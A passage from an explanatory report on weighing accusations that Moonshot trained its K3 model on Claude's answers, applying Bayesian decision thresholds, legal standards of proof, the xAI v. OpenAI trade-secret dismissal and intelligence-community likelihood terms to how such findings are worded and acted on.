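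VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the safeguards to mainly affect updates between flagship models. Flagships depend more on computing power for the first and longest stage of training. K3 was a flagship, so Chan's argument makes it less likely that distillation produced most of its gain.

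Moonshot's denial in July mainly concerned this claim. The company told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

#### More than its rivals

Some evidence for the broad claim weakens the claim that Moonshot stands out. The agencies accuse six companies of similar conduct, which makes it more likely that each one distilled American models but less likely that Moonshot differs from the rest. In its September report, Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges to named developers, and Moonshot accounts for 23 million of them, or about 12 percent. In the authorship study, the three detectors also attributed nearly all of the text from a rival's model, GLM-5.3, to Claude.

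### Deriving a threshold for action

Whether 95 percent, or 14 percent, is enough depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *C1* the cost of a false accusation and *C2* the cost of missing a true case. Accusing the developer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C1*, because it does harm when the claim is false. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pC2*. Accusing is the better choice when

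*pC2* > (1 − *p*)*C1*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a missed case, the threshold for accusing is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. At that probability, accusing and not accusing have the same expected harm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

The threshold depends only on how harmful one mistake is relative to the other, so nobody has to measure either harm in absolute terms. But the people deciding must count harm to others as well as to themselves. A company that wrongly accuses a rival bears little of the harm and may even gain, so it would set the threshold far too low if it considered only its own interests.

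### Standards in court

The three best-known legal standards of proof can be read as thresholds of this kind. American courts set no official percentage for the two higher standards, so the figures for those two are common interpretations.

| Standard | Usual interpretation | Cost of a false finding relative to a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Above 50% | Equal |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | 3 times |
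| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90 to 95% or more | 9 to 19 times |

Most civil lawsuits use the balance of probabilities (in the United States, a "preponderance of the evidence"). American courts require clear and convincing evidence for some serious civil claims, such as fraud in many states. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because they consider a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio implies that courts should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

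Courts often reject purely statistical evidence even when it meets the required probability, so these percentages only partly describe the law.

American plaintiffs must first plead a plausible claim, which the subscribers in *Twombly* failed to do. This requirement isn't in the table because it tests the plaintiff's allegations, before the evidence is presented.

#### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

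Elon Musk's company xAI failed to meet that requirement in a trade secrets lawsuit. Eight of its engineers and executives left in the summer of 2025, nearly all for OpenAI, and xAI sued OpenAI in September. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), xAI alleged that one engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another had copied files to his own device. Both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through an encrypted app around that time.

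On 24 February 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. Possessing a trade secret does not by itself make a company liable for misappropriating it, and xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the former employees used anything stolen after they joined OpenAI.

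Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that an early victory had made xAI's case against OpenAI harder. xAI had separately sued Xuechen Li, the engineer accused of uploading the source code, and obtained a temporary order that barred him from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer. Because Li never started work there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used his knowledge of the code through his employment.

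The judge gave xAI until 17 March to revise its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she refused because xAI should have investigated before suing.

The revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Stempel's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises xAI's theory that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, knew that its next update could not compete with xAI's Grok 4, and wanted Li's knowledge. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as calling questions about previous work "a routine part of the hiring process". In Bayesian terms, such questions have a likelihood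 ratio near 1, because an employer would ask them whether or not it wanted trade secrets.

xAI had alleged access and motive in detail but very little about use. The judge did not find that OpenAI was innocent. She held that the facts xAI alleged would not support its conclusion even if they were true.

Tishler argues that this requirement is especially hard to meet in disputes about AI, because outsiders can rarely see whether a stolen file influenced a model. Such influence is sometimes visible in ordinary products. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2017 case in which a company had been unable to make a compact hose until it received another firm's confidential designs, and then released one that used the same concept. The court let the case proceed.

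Anthropic alleges that Moonshot itself saved Claude's answers and extracted their reasoning to train its models. Whatever the legal basis of a lawsuit, that allegation connects Moonshot to the use of the disputed material, a connection xAI never made for OpenAI. A complaint that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable would be weaker, since Anthropic has published no facts that link the two.

### Standards in intelligence, science and journalism

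American intelligence agencies separate two things that accusers often combine: how probable a claim is, and how good the evidence for it is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It sets seven terms for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
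| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is a separate judgement about the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst may think a claim very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one source. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires them to describe their sources, state their assumptions, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, say what would change their minds.

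The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. Neither did the 2007 version, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies had used the terms inconsistently as a result.

These distinctions apply to the accusations against Moonshot. Anthropic has "high confidence" about which company was behind the campaigns, which is not the same as a 95 percent probability that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers. The American agencies say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they state as fact the more specific claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's data, without giving a likelihood.

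Scientific papers have no single standard of proof, but they have to describe a method that others can repeat and report its error rate, as Chen and Du do for their test. A paper can also establish a resemblance without identifying its cause, as the paper on K3's response to Claude's reasoning did.

A newsroom's standard of proof depends on whether it reports an accusation or makes one. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* needed to establish only that the authorities had made the accusation, which their published advisory proves. To state in its own voice that Moonshot distilled Fable, a newsroom would need evidence of the distillation itself, preferably from independent sources, and should give Moonshot a chance to respond. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports both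 the accusation and the Chinese embassy's rejection of it. SecureWorld described the same advisory, so the three articles together provide only one source for the claim about Fable.

### A sanction, a news story and an audit

The table applies the threshold formula to three actions, using illustrative costs. The last two columns use the corrected result for the broad claim (95.2 percent before rounding) and the estimate for Fable.

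| Action | *C1* to *C2* | Threshold | Claude in general (95%) | Fable (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | 19 to 1 | 95% | Barely passes | Fails |
| News story that asserts the claim | 4 to 1 | 80% | Passes | Fails |
| Request for an audit | 1 to 9 | 10% | Passes | Passes |

A mistaken sanction could do Moonshot great harm. TechCentral says the trade blacklisting that Bessent threatened could severely restrict the company's access to American chips, software and cloud services. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Small corrections to the probability therefore matter. The evidence in Moonshot's favour lowered it from 95 to 91 percent, which is below the threshold for a sanction but still above the one for a news story.

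A government could also choose a sanction that requires less proof. If it punishes Moonshot for obtaining Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, it has to prove who ran the accounts, but not what K3 learned from those answers. General rules require even less proof. VOA describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts certain overseas data centres from supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Officials can apply it to Moonshot without deciding whether Moonshot distilled anything.

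A false story would damage Moonshot's reputation, but the newspaper could publish a correction. If few of the original readers would see it, the threshold should be higher than 80 percent.

The threshold for an audit is low because an innocent developer loses little and may clear its name. This assumes that the auditor is independent and keeps the developer's data confidential. If the auditor worked for a competitor, the audit could expose trade secrets, so a mistaken request would risk much more harm and a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt.

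### How to word a finding

A careful finding states which of the four claims it supports, how likely that claim is, and whose evidence it depends on. The following form of words separates likelihood from confidence, as the directive requires:

> [Developer] [likelihood term] [had access to, used, gained from, or used more than its rivals] [technique], involving [teacher] and [student]. The evidence is [evidence], from [source]. Outsiders [can or cannot] check it. Confidence in this evidence is [level] because [reason]. The main alternative explanation is [explanation]. [Test or record] could change this finding.

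With the illustrative probability of 91 percent, a finding about K3 could read:

> Moonshot very likely trained K3 on answers collected from at least one Claude model. This finding does not establish that Moonshot used Fable, that Claude produced most of K3's gain, or that Moonshot distilled more than its rivals. The evidence consists of outside researchers' tests of K3, which others can repeat, and account records that Anthropic has not released. Confidence in this evidence is moderate, because the tests used few control models and the main traces may share a cause. The main innocent explanation is that K3 learned Claude's habits from the web. A search of K3's training data for answers that Anthropic logged could change this finding.

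Each claim needs its own wording. The illustrative 14 percent for Fable falls in the "very unlikely" band. Writing that Moonshot "may have" trained K3 on Fable would be true but unhelpful, because readers could take it to mean anything from 5 to 60 percent.

### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Treating opportunity as use | The argument would be just as convincing with a rival's name in it |
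| Choosing a reference class to suit the conclusion | The accuser defines the group after seeing the result, or includes only accused companies |
| Counting one cause twice | A single innocent explanation would account for several of the multiplied ratios |
| Counting repetition as confirmation | Every report leads back to the same advisory or the same logs |
| Testing only the suspect | The accuser gives no results for rivals' models |
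| Omitting contrary evidence | Every likelihood ratio in the calculation is above 1 |
| Changing the teacher | The evidence concerns Claude, but the conclusion names Fable |
| Treating quantity as contribution | The accuser gives a number of exchanges but no estimate of the model's score without them |
| Reading a p-value as the probability of innocence | The accuser turns a p-value of 0.02 into a 98 percent chance of guilt without using a base rate |
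| Reading confidence as likelihood | "High confidence" appears without saying which inference it describes |
| Accepting a denial of a different claim | The accusation concerns training data, but the reply concerns the source of the model's performance |
| Using one threshold for every purpose | The same evidence supposedly justifies both an audit and a sanction, with no mention of the cost of being wrong |
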